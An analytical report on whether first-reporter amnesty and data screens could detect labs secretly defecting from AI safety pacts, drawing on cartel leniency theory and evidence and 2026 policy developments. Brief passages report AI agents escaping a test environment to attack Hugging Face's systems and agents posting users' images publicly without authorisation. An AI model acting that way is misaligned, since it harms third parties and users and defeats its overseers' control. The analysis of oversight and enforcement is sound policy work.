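# Whether first-reporter incentives and public-data screens can expose defection from AI safety pacts

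## What AI safety pacts are, and how they differ from cartels

An AI safety pact is an agreement among AI developers to limit or condition what they build, train or release, for safety. The most important developers are the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few others). Interest in such pacts grew sharply in 2026, as did interest in an old problem with agreements between competitors, which is that a lab that secretly breaks the terms gains an advantage over every rival that keeps them. Competition authorities have spent decades learning to uncover secret dealings between firms, mainly by offering amnesty to the first conspirator to come forward and by running statistical tests on prices and bids. Whether either tool could expose a lab that cheats on a safety pact depends on how closely the cheating resembles the conduct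 these tools target.

A cartel is a secret agreement among competitors to fix prices, rig bids, share markets or limit output. In a rigged tender, the firms agree beforehand which of them will win, and the others deliberately bid too high. American courts treat such agreements as illegal when they serve only to restrict competition, without asking what harm they did in a particular market, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Buyers see only the resulting price, which looks much like any other. The proof is in the members' messages and in the memories of the managers who met.

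Leniency is full or partial immunity for a wrongdoer who reports an offence and cooperates with the investigation. In cartel law, the first to report gains the most. The modern American programme dates from 1993, when the Department of Justice rewrote an earlier policy that few firms had used. The first company to qualify avoids criminal prosecution, while its partners must negotiate for reduced penalties. In return, the authority gains a witness who took part in the cartel.

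A screen is a statistical test run on available data to pick out conduct that deserves a closer look. An investigator might look for losing bids a suspiciously even distance above the winning one, or for a price that stays flat while the cost of raw materials swings. A positive result, or flag, is a reason to investigate but is not proof on its own, since honest firms produce odd numbers too.

### What a pact could require, and how a lab could cheat

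In this report, defection means secretly breaking a pact while claiming to comply. A lab that announces its withdrawal does not defect in this sense, however much damage it does, because its rivals can see the change and respond. The case is harder when a lab's own systems break a rule without anyone there noticing. For example, the newsletter AI Central describes OpenAI agents that posted users' images to public hosting sites without the company's knowledge. Such an event becomes defection if the lab finds out, keeps quiet and still claims to comply.

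A cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest term to write down. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, already uses a compute figure, though to decide which developers it covers rather than to limit training. It would cover only those that train models above 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, passes that threshold in about 29 days. Under a cap, a lab could defect by running longer than it reports or by leaving part of the work out of the count. For example, if the cap is 10²⁷ operations, a lab could declare 9 × 10²⁶ for its main run without reporting another 4 × 10²⁶ for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training by trial and reward. The true total would be 1.3 × 10²⁷. If the pact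 doesn't say whether later stages count, the same conduct might be exploiting a loophole rather than cheating.

A pause after a failed test needs a different sort of rule. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed common safety standards, and Holland & Knight suggest that these could be capability checkpoints. For example, if a model can break into software on its own at a certain success rate, its developer would have to obtain stated safety certifications before training it further or deploying it. This obligation depends on a test result, and the lab runs the test unless the pact provides otherwise. A defector could tell its partners that it had stopped work and continue under another project name. Or it could give the model few tools and little time during the test, so that the measured success rate stays below the threshold.

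When outsiders test a model before release, the lab no longer scores its own model, but it still chooses which version they test. It could submit an earlier or more restrained version than the one it ships. It could also use the model internally for months before any outsider examines it. Whether internal use breaches the pact depends on what "release" means, and a lab could dispute this for a long time if the pact didn't define the word.

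The hardest pact term to define is a limit on automated AI research. Labs use AI systems to speed up the development of more capable ones, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Amodei has suggested that governments might agree on a "speed limit" for it, according to the Associated Press report *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* in the Los Angeles Times. A lab might secretly break such a limit without new buildings or chips. It would have AI agents do more of the work on its existing machines, with less human review, and would attribute their work to staff in its reports.

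### What exists in late 2026

No public agreement among the labs appears to contain terms as definite as these. There is an appeal, some unilateral pledges and one joint commitment, and only the pledges and the commitment can be broken.

The appeal is a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", signed by employees of the leading AI companies. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures on 28 July, and Fortune (2026) put the number above 1,200 a day later. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for a pause. According to the summary in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow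 down alone, and that the means of slowing down together do not yet exist.

The signers agreed on little else. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter as companies. But the letter is a request to someone else, so endorsing it did not bind either company to anything it could secretly breach.

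Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, went further. He wrote it partly in response to an incident in July, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI escaped their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His plan has three steps. Labs would first admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with continuing access to its systems and staff. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei conceded that this step would need government help, since antitrust law may forbid some of it. Finally, governments, including authoritarian ones, would make a series of increasingly difficult agreements. These would range from a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, through testing before release and the speed limit on self-improvement,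 to a full pause.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called the evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would do the same. Both pledges are unilateral. Neither is conditional on the other, and the labs have not agreed on what an evaluator may see. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that independent auditing will remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until the companies settle and publish what they are committing to.

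The other replies were supportive but vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, traced them over nine hours on one Saturday. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the lab SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and said that the details needed working through. Berkowitz concluded that industry moguls had "vowed to limit themselves", but this overstates the posts he quoted, which contain no number, date or rule. He added that it remained to be seen whether the CEOs agreed on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start pacing at once, without the government, and said that failing to do so would expose the whole campaign as a bid for favourable regulation.

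On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a joint commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems they reveal. An external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee all of this.

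The Accord is voluntary. AI Central observes that the 308-word text uses "should" throughout and includes no deadline, named auditor or consequence for a company that falls short. AI Central is opinionated and hostile to what it sees as an attempt by large labs to write their own rules, but nothing since has contradicted its claim that the Accord has no penalties.

The deadlines changed on 3 December, when the signatories met officials from the administration's AI task force and agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. The report mentions no penalty for missing these dates. The task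 force had already told the labs in October to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The Accord is therefore only a weak form of pact. It sets conditions on how a lab supervises training and deployment, but doesn't cap compute or require a pause. If AI Central is right that every signatory already had such controls, the companies gave up little by signing and would gain little by cheating. A lab could still defect by steering its auditor away from the models that matter or by leaving failures out of its reports to the board committee. It would be far more tempted to cheat under a pact that delayed its next model by six months.

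Congress could impose firmer duties, but it had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described the states as filling the gap. The FRONTIER Act would require developers of the largest models to publish information about them, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent verification, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). One of the bill's two authors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, was rewriting it in November to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report cited in *November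 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes.

A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It was still in committee on 26 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a gap in the bill, which covers only systems that companies offer to others and only incidents outside structured testing. The July breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. A secret breach of a safety pact could easily fall into the same gap, since much of what a pact would restrict happens before a model has any customers.

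Other proposals are more drastic. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Crowell & Moring cite news reports of a planned bill with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. None of these bills is a pact, because the state would impose the duties whether or not the labs had agreed on anything. But a statute could supply the compulsory audits and penalties that the Accord lacks. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and any bill not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

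### A secret agreement and a secret breach

An AI safety pact is an open agreement among labs. A lab that breaches it does so in secret, and the other members are the victims. In a cartel, the agreement itself is secret and every member is guilty.

When five cement makers fix a price, managers at all five know about the offence, and any one firm can give evidence that convicts the other four. The builders who overpay may never suspect anything. If five AI labs agree to cap their training runs and one exceeds the cap, the other four know the terms but are unaware of the breach, and they are at a disadvantage for as long as they comply. The evidence is inside the lab that broke the pact, and perhaps with a contractor or a supplier of computing power.

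Another difference is that defecting from a cartel, which means secretly undercutting the agreed price, is good for customers and welcome to the authorities. This secret discount is still the closest equivalent to a lab's breach of a safety pact, and the other cartel members are the ones who try to detect it. Some cartels have exchanged monthly sales figures to do this, or paid outside accountants to check them. Labs in a pact would therefore share some of the cartel's own monitoring problem as well as the competition authority's, though they could monitor each other openly. They would have expertise and a strong motive to look for breaches, which a cartel's customers seldom have, but they would also have a commercial reason to accuse a rival on thin evidence.

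Three differences between AI safety pacts and cartels make it hard to apply antitrust tools unchanged. The first is that a lab usually defects alone. Leniency works in large part because each conspirator fears that another will confess first, whereas a lone defector has only insiders to fear, meaning the employees, contractors and suppliers' staff who may know what it did.

Pacts also carry no criminal penalties. Executives who fix prices can go to prison in the United States, so immunity is worth a great deal to them. Arnold & Porter suggest that companies that fail to honour the Accord could face actions over deceptive practices and, if a public company has misled its investors, securities enforcement. Those risks are real, but amnesty from them is worth much less than immunity from criminal prosecution.

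The last difference is what outsiders can measure. A purchasing agency may hold records of thousands of bids for similar jobs, each with a date, a bidder and a price. A frontier lab carries out few very large training runs and announces them when it likes, if at all. Outsiders have to rely on indirect signals such as electricity use, chip purchases and the timing of releases. These signals are noisier than prices because each has innocent explanations. For example, a jump in a data centre's power use may come from a forbidden training run or from serving a few million new customers.

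## How amnesty for the first to report breaks up cartels

Firms in a cartel cannot ask a court to enforce their agreement, so each has to trust the others to charge the agreed price and keep quiet about it, often for years. Amnesty for the first firm to report undermines this trust, since any partner might already have gone to the investigators.

### What the reporter gives and gets

The U.S. Department of Justice sets out its leniency rules in *Criminal Enforcement*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors. Companies and individuals can apply for leniency after taking part in price fixing, bid rigging or market sharing. The Department tailored the policy to these offences, according to its *Leniency Policy* page, and has separate rules for companies that disclose other crimes.

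The best terms, called Type A leniency in the manual, go to a company that comes forward before the Department has opened an investigation or heard about the cartel from anyone else. The company escapes prosecution, and so do its current directors, officers and employees if they cooperate fully. After an investigation has begun, a company can still get Type B leniency if it is the first to qualify and prosecutors don't yet have evidence likely to convict it. The Department then decides whether to protect its staff. A firm that coerced others into the cartel, or clearly led or started it, cannot get either type. Managers can also apply on their own behalf before an investigation starts, and if one applies before the company does, the company can no longer get Type A leniency.

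A company that has just found a suspicious email may need months to work out what happened, and a rival could report first in the meantime. The Department therefore issues markers, which hold an applicant's place in the queue. While a marker lasts, nobody else can get one for the same conspiracy. To get a marker, a company has to identify itself, say that it has found some evidence of a violation, describe the conduct in general terms and name the industry. According to JD Supra, the Department appears to have stopped giving anonymous markers in 2022 and now tells companies to ask for a marker at the first sign of possible wrongdoing.

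To earn amnesty, the applicant must then confess as a company, rather than pass on the confessions of a few employees, and cooperate throughout the investigation. It must also do its best to compensate victims, repair the harm and improve its compliance programme. A conditional letter protects the company while it does this. The Department normally issues the final letter only after any prosecutions of the other members have ended, which gives it leverage over its main witness until then.

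Companies that report after the first get less leniency. In the United States, they may still avoid a conviction in some circumstances, especially if an effective compliance programme allowed them to find the misconduct and report promptly, according to Justice Department guidance quoted in *DOJ Antitrust Division Updates Leniency Policy Highlighting Prompt Reporting Requirement*. The European Commission discounts their fines. In most cases where a second company applied, it received at least 40% off and frequently 50%, the maximum, according to Competition Policy International's *Leniency Will Remain an Essential Part of...* (2019). Settling the case takes off another 10%. In the Commission's case against truck makers, companies that cooperated saved about €1.5 billion.

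### A game between two firms

A simple game with made-up numbers shows why the order of reporting matters so much. Two firms have fixed a price, and each expects to earn another 30 from continuing. If the authority convicts them, each pays a fine of 100. Without a report, the authority detects the cartel with probability p. A firm that reports gives up the 30, but the first to report pays no fine and the other pays the full 100. If both rush to report, each has an even chance of being first and expects to pay 50.

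| | Firm B stays silent | Firm B reports |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A stays silent | A: 30 − 100p, B: 30 − 100p | A: −100, B: 0 |
| Firm A reports | A: 0, B: −100 | A: −50, B: −50 |

If firm A expects B to report, silence would cost A 100 and reporting would cost it 50, so A should report too, whatever the value of p. Mutual reporting is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing only its own choice. But if A expects B to stay silent, silence is worth 30 − 100p to A and reporting is worth zero. When p is 0.1, silence is worth 20, so A stays silent. Mutual silence is then also an equilibrium, and a much better one for the firms. When p is above 0.3, silence is worth less than zero even if B stays silent, so reporting is always better.

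Below 0.3, everything depends on how far A trusts B. Let q be the probability, in A's view, that B will report. Silence is the better choice only if

(1 − q)(30 − 100p) − 100q > −50q.

If the authority's chance of detecting the cartel without a report (p) is 0.1, A should stay silent only if it thinks the chance that B will report (q) is below about 29%. At p = 0.2, that threshold falls to about 17%, so the authority can make a cartel more fragile without making silence irrational. Even if p is zero, A should report once it thinks B is more than 37.5% likely to do so. Raising the fine from 100 to 1,000 while p stays at zero lowers that threshold to about 6%.

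Without amnesty, the first reporter would have to pay the full 100, so A would never gain by reporting, however little it trusted B.

Real firms also have to guess at p, and they may guess differently. The economist Joseph Harrington studied this in *Corporate Leniency Programs When Firms Have Private Information* (2013), where each cartel member has its own information about whether the authority could convict without a confession. A firm may report because it fears conviction, which Harrington calls the prosecution effect, or because it fears that another firm will apply. In the two-firm game, A might put p at only 0.1 and still have to report because it suspects that B has seen something alarming and puts p at 0.4.

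Spagnolo's *Divide et Impera* (2004) had already put distrust at the centre of the theory. Under leniency, a member that secretly undercuts the cartel price can avoid the fine by reporting at the same time. An earlier version of the paper adds that leniency makes collusion riskier in the sense of the game theorists Harsanyi and Selten, who compared equilibria by how much a player stands to lose if the other does something unexpected. If p is zero and A thinks B is equally likely to report or stay silent, A expects to lose 35 by staying silent and 25 by reporting.

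Spagnolo's ideal programme would pay the first reporter the fines collected from everyone else, which goes further than any programme that authorities run. In the game, reporting alone would then earn 100, more than the 30 from continued collusion, even if p is zero. Mutual silence would no longer be an equilibrium, and the authority could deter cartels without spending anything on detection.

### How leniency can make collusion cheaper

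Amnesty also reduces the fine a cartel member expects to pay, which can encourage firms to collude. Massimo Motta and Michele Polo raised this problem in 2003, in the work that opened the economic theory of leniency. Using the numbers above, suppose the authority opens an investigation with probability 0.4 and always wins. Without leniency, each firm expects to pay 40, more than the 30 it would gain, so the cartel doesn't form. Suppose instead that the authority offers amnesty to the first firm that confesses after the investigation has opened. Both firms then rush to confess and each pays 50 on average, so the expected fine falls to 20 and the cartel becomes worth joining. Neither firm wants to report earlier, because it would lose the 30.

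The result changes if investigations often fail. If the authority could win only a quarter of its cases without a confession, each firm would expect to pay 10 under the old rules. Confessions under leniency would raise this to 20. Motta and Polo concluded that leniency interrupts more cartels and shortens investigations, which makes it worthwhile for an authority with too few resources to prevent collusion. They therefore regarded it as a second-best policy.

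*On the Design of Leniency Programs* (2013), by Zhijun Chen and Patrick Rey, examines how generous an authority should be. If the discounts are too large, firms can agree to collude and confess in every period so that all of them pay reduced fines. Harrington favours limiting leniency to the first informant in *Optimal Corporate Leniency Programs* (2008). In the two-firm game, a 50% discount for the second reporter would halve the expected cost of a race, from 50 to 25, and reduce the fear that makes a cartel unstable. The European discounts bring the Commission more evidence, but they also reduce this fear.

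### Evidence from real cartels

Researchers can't count the cartels that remain secret, so they have to infer the effect of leniency from those that authorities discover. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, used all American cartel indictments and information reports (charges filed without a grand jury) from 1985 to 2005, a period that includes several years before and after the 1993 revision. If the new policy helped the Department find cartels, discoveries should have jumped soon after it began. If it also discouraged firms from forming new ones, discoveries should then have fallen because there were fewer cartels to find.

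Miller's results fit both predictions. *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023), a background note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes an immediate increase in discoveries followed by a quick return to the earlier level. The increase remained when Miller controlled for the business cycle, the Antitrust Division's budget and the fines it imposed. This is good evidence that leniency helps authorities find cartels, but the evidence for deterrence is weaker. Discoveries would also fall if the policy first exposed a backlog of old cartels and few easy cases were left. As Lapenta points out, Miller also has to assume that the cartels the Department found resemble those it missed.

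European evidence is less encouraging. Brenner (2009), using data from 1990 to 2003, found no sign that the European Commission's 1996 programme had made collusion harder. Most of those years came before an important revision in 2002, so the result may reflect a weak early design rather than a fault in the idea of amnesty.

The number of applications is easier to observe. Lapenta cites a Justice Department official's figures, according to which the US application rate rose twenty-fold after 1993. But the Department also stepped up criminal enforcement during that period, and the threat of prison may have contributed as much to the rise as the new rules did.

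### Evidence from the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can see every cartel that forms. For *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2011) put 256 students at a university in Rome into pairs that sold competing products. Each student chose a price from 0 to 12. Competition would lead both to charge 3 and earn 100 points each, while in a perfect cartel both would charge 9 and earn 180 each. A student who charged 7 against a partner's 9 earned 296 and left the partner with 20.

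Before choosing, the two could spend 30 seconds agreeing on a price, which made them liable to a fine. Either could report the cartel secretly, before the partner saw their price, or openly afterwards. In some sessions, the reporter and the partner both paid the full fine. In the leniency sessions, a lone reporter paid nothing, and if both reported, each paid half. The experimenters also varied the fine and the chance that a random audit would expose the cartel.

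Their most striking result came from sessions without audits. There, a fine of 1,000 points with leniency reduced attempts to form a cartel by nearly 50 percentage points compared with sessions where cartels were legal, and by 25.8 percentage points compared with the same fine without leniency. Even without audits, students could lose 1,000 points if a partner reported them, so the fine could still deter them, although classic theories of deterrence predict no effect when the chance of detection is zero. Every student who undercut the agreed price in these leniency sessions also secretly reported the cartel, though there were only 20 such cases.

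Under leniency, adding a 2% chance of an audit reduced attempts by only another 2.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, compared with 16 percentage points without leniency. The size of the fine mattered more. When the experimenters cut it from 1,000 to 200 points and raised the chance of an audit from 2% to 10%, the expected fine from audits stayed at 20 points, but attempts under leniency rose by 9.3 percentage points. Bigoni and colleagues conclude that fear of betrayal, rather than fear of the authority, was mostly what deterred participants.

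However, the cartels that survived under leniency charged higher prices. In the sessions with the high fine and no audits, pairs that communicated charged 7.93 on average under leniency, 6.76 without it and 4.87 where cartels were legal. The partners who still colluded under leniency may simply have trusted each other more. *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, a 2012 companion experiment by the same team, found that leniency deterred cartels but stabilised those that remained, apparently because subjects expected to fare worse after a betrayal. When the experimenters also paid reporters a reward, subjects reported cartels systematically and prices fell.

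These results may not apply to executives. A fine of 1,000 points was worth €5, and the students played against strangers whom they could not threaten or reassure outside the game. The results are most useful for comparing rules, since the same kind of people played under each set of rules.

### Why firms apply less often than they did

Authorities came to rely heavily on confessions. Between 2006 and 2017, all but two of the European Commission's cartel investigations that led to decisions began with an immunity applicant, according to a review that Lapenta cites. But applications fell by 65% across 51 jurisdictions between 2015 and 2021, and by 58% among OECD members.

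The numbers have partly recovered since. The OECD's *A Decade of OECD Competition Trends* (2025), whose leniency figures exclude the United States, records increases of 12% in 2021, 23% in 2022 and 58% in 2023, then a fall of 20% in 2024. It puts the 2023 total at 383, the highest since 2016. Compounding the yearly changes puts the 2024 total about 37% below that of 2015.

Figures for 2025 come from law firms and measure something different. A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement* counts 26 decisions in immunity or leniency cases, up from 21 the year before, but these decisions may follow applications made years earlier. The *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026) finds that leniency applications led to 11% of enforcement actions in 2025, compared with 32% for complaints and 25% for the authorities' own initiative. The report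 also covers abuses by dominant firms, where there is no partner to report, so leniency's share of cartel cases was probably higher.

The hopeful explanation for the fall is that leniency worked and fewer cartels now exist. In *Global antitrust enforcement on the wane, OECD head says*, Ferrari and Crofts (2025) report that the OECD's secretary-general mentioned deterrence and the growing complexity of cases as possible reasons for the wider drop in antitrust cases. Lapenta is sceptical, because studies in Europe and the United States suggest that the proportion of undetected cartels has stayed high and fairly stable. However, these studies rest on strong assumptions, so they do not settle whether fewer cartels exist.

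Leniency may also have undermined its own effect by overloading prosecutors. Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang have modelled an authority with limited staff that receives a wave of confessions. Prosecutors busy with those cases start fewer investigations of their own, so firms that keep quiet are less likely to be caught. In this model, a leniency programme can even increase the number of cartels if it draws enough resources away from other cases. In the two-firm game, a fall in p from 0.35 to 0.15 would make silence an equilibrium again.

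Private damages also deter confession, because amnesty covers the government's penalties but customers who overpaid can still sue. The applicant is often their easiest target, since it has little reason to appeal and the decision against it becomes final early. If each firm in the example also had to pay customers 20 once the cartel came to light, reporting first would cost 20 instead of nothing, and silence would be worth 30 − 120p. The detection risk needed to make reporting the better choice would rise from 0.3 to about 0.42.

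Legislators have tried to soften this. American law limits a successful applicant's liability to the actual damage, while other members can owe three times as much. EU law generally spares the immunity recipient from paying for harm to its partners' customers unless those partners cannot pay in full. The evidence that lawsuits caused the decline is mixed. Applications fell in most of nine EU countries after they recently introduced private claims, but in some the fall had already begun. Applications fell similarly in the United States, where the rules had not changed. In a laboratory market with three firms, Bodnar and colleagues (2021) found notably fewer applications when victims could sue, but the difference was not statistically significant.

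Confessing also takes more work than it used to. A firm may have to search years of records and deal with authorities in several countries at once. In a survey from 2019 and 2020, 17% of practitioners and 13% of regulators named administrative burdens and cooperation requirements as the main reason for the decline. Lapenta thinks no single explanation is sufficient, which seems right given how much the timing varies between countries.

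### What the tool needs

Leniency depends first on shared guilt. An innocent firm has no use for amnesty, and a firm that broke the law alone has no partner who might report it first. When several firms broke the law together, prosecutors can excuse one and still punish the others. Excusing them all would remove most of the deterrent.

Each member must also hold evidence against the rest, as cartel members usually do. If B knew so little that its report would convict A only one time in five, A would expect to lose 20 from the report instead of 100, and would have much less reason to report first.

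The penalty has to be heavy, and firms have to believe that they will face it. With a fine of 20 in the two-firm game and no other risk of detection, A would stay silent even if it thought B was 70% likely to report. It is less clear whether the penalty has to include prison. The European Commission can only fine companies, yet in a 2017 survey the EU attributed 80% of its cartel detections to leniency. Australia received fewer leniency applications in the four years after it introduced prison sentences for cartel offences in 2009, possibly because people who risk prison watch their partners more closely and punish disloyalty more severely. The American experience suggests that the threat of prison can encourage reporting, so criminal penalties may help most where executives already expect prosecutors to use them.

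For amnesty to work, cartel members must also face a real risk of detection without a confession. The Rome experiment suggests that distrust can deter cartels even when this risk is zero, but the students had only 30 seconds to reach an agreement with a stranger. Executives who have colluded for ten years may trust each other enough to keep quiet when p is below 0.3. An authority can unsettle them only if it has other ways of finding out, such as customer complaints, statistical screens or employees who report for a reward.

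Finally, the reporter has to know what it will get. If A thought reporting first gave it only a 60% chance of amnesty, it would expect to pay 40, and with a loyal partner it would stay silent at any detection risk below 0.7. The American manual therefore states that the Department will grant leniency to an organisation that meets the conditions, rather than leaving the whole decision to a prosecutor. Lapenta notes that a little uncertainty about the discounts for later applicants can help, because a firm that doesn't know how much its evidence is worth has a reason to hand over all of it.

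## What is left of the race to report when one lab defects alone

Suppose one lab secretly exceeds a compute cap that the other members of a pact respect. With the same made-up numbers as in the two-firm cartel game, it expects to gain 30 from the breach and faces a penalty of 100 if caught. If it reports itself first, it gets amnesty but must give up the gain, for example by deleting the model, so reporting is worth zero. Silence is worth 30 − 100p, where p is the probability that the breach is discovered without a report. The lab should report only if p is above 0.3.

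At p = 0.1, a cartel member might still have had to report in case its partner reported first. The lone lab has no partner in the offence, so silence is worth 20 to it. The other labs' distrust matters only if it leads them to look harder and so raises p.

A lab that had known from the start that p was above 0.3 would have expected to lose by defecting, so it would have complied. Amnesty therefore appeals mainly to labs whose position has changed since the breach. The risk of detection may have risen because a new evaluator is about to arrive. The gain may have shrunk because a rival released a better model. If only 8 of the original 30 is left, the lab should report once p exceeds 0.08. Or managers may have just learned that a team broke the rule without permission, in which case they never weighed the risk.

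The lone lab also has little reason to hurry. A cartel member that waits a week may lose the only full amnesty to a partner, but the lone lab has no partner who could report first. If it expects a month's notice before any audit, its best plan is to keep quiet until the notice comes. A pact could prevent this by ending the amnesty when an audit is announced, or by setting a deadline that runs from the day the lab learns of the breach. But a deadline only makes the lab choose sooner, and at p = 0.1 it would still choose to stay silent.

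### What a reduced penalty can still achieve

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives the standard theory of confession by a single offender. In the model, an authority examines people with probability p and imposes a sanction s on those it finds guilty. Anyone who confesses beforehand receives a smaller sanction r and is not examined. A guilty person confesses if r is no more than ps. If s is 100 and the chance of examination is 10%, r must be 10 or less. In the lab's case, giving up the gain is like a sanction of 30 for confessing, which is why p has to reach 0.3.

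If a pact let the lab keep 20 of its gain, the lab would be willing to report at p = 0.1. However, it would still defect, because it would come out 20 ahead whether it reported or stayed silent. Kaplow and Shavell claim only that setting r equal to ps produces the same behaviour as before at a lower cost of enforcement. Leniency for groups can also raise expected penalties without any extra spending on investigation, because one offender's report makes it more likely that the others are caught, as Landeo and Spier (2018) point out in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency*.

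A lone offender's confession saves resources by letting the authority carry out fewer examinations. An authority that examines 20% of 1,000 firms carries out 200 examinations. If 100 guilty firms confess, it needs only 180 to examine the remaining 900 at that rate. In a pact of five labs, one confession would save a fifth of one examination. Even this saving may disappear if the pact relies on embedded evaluators. Kaplow and Shavell note that confessions may save nothing when officers are posted to watch everyone, as traffic police are, because the officers have to stay at their posts however many drivers confess. An evaluator with continuing access to a lab would have to stay in much the same way.

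Early clean-up is a better reason for a pact to encourage confession. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) models firms that always clean up if they report, but otherwise do so only if the authority catches them. For a lab, cleaning up could mean stopping the training run, securing the model against theft and testing it for dangerous abilities before anyone uses it. These steps are worth more in the second week of a forbidden run than after release, especially if the lab has published the model for anyone to download, because it can't recall the copies.

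Innes also finds that the authority can set stiffer penalties for firms that don't report without adding to its costs, and so deter as much with less enforcement. In the lab's case, raising the penalty from 100 to 300 would lower the detection risk needed for a report from 0.3 to 0.1. Rablen and Samuel (2021), in *Self-reporting and Market Structure*, summarize later work by Innes as finding that offenders also spend less on hiding when they can confess.

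All this doesn't necessarily improve compliance, even in Rablen and Samuel's own model, which has a few large firms and a regulator that weighs the harm they cause against the cost of auditing them. If large and small firms cost the same to audit, the best policy with self-reporting involves fewer audits and less compliance in a concentrated market than the best policy without it. If larger firms cost more to audit, the result reverses. Frontier AI is certainly concentrated, and larger labs probably cost more to audit, so the model doesn't give a clear prediction for a safety pact.

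Generous terms can also encourage defection. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) argue that where deterrence is weak, discounts for companies that report themselves can increase social harm by making misconduct more profitable. Suppose p is 0.35, so that a lab expects to lose 5 by defecting and therefore complies. If the pact then offers an amnesty that lets a lab keep its gains so far, the lab could defect, take the first 20 of the gain before anyone investigates, and confess. To prevent this, the pact would have to recover the gain, which is harder with a lab than with a polluter because the researchers would still know which training methods worked even if the model were deleted.

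### What companies confess to the environmental regulator

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy has offered leniency to single offenders that report themselves. The agency's civil penalties generally have two parts. One reflects the gravity of the violation, and the other takes back what the company gained from it. A company that finds and reports its own violation can have the gravity part waived, or cut by 75% if it didn't find the violation through systematic checks. The agency can still collect the economic gain. It also won't recommend criminal prosecution of a company that discloses a crime and meets the policy's conditions.

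The conditions address several problems a pact would face. A company has 21 days to report after anyone working for it has reasonable grounds to think a violation may have occurred, and usually 60 days to correct it. It must report before a regulator would probably have found the violation anyway, so it can't wait for an inspection. Repeat violations and those that caused serious actual harm don't qualify. New owners of a facility get better terms if they disclose violations they find there. A similar rule might suit a lab under new management, since the new managers have less to lose by exposing their predecessors' breach.

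Between 1995 and 2020, more than 10,000 entities used the policy to disclose violations at nearly 28,000 facilities, according to EPA (2021). But more than half of the violations concerned a single law that requires companies to report hazardous chemicals to the authorities and the public.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared the violations companies confessed with those the agency found itself. They classified about 3,400 violations in 137 self-reported cases from 1994 to 1999 and compared them with thousands of ordinary enforcement cases from the same years. Companies rarely confessed to actual emissions. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations and 17.0% of those in the ordinary cases. Of 600 disclosed violations the agency highlighted in one newsletter, 511 were failures by the telephone company GTE to notify authorities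 about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

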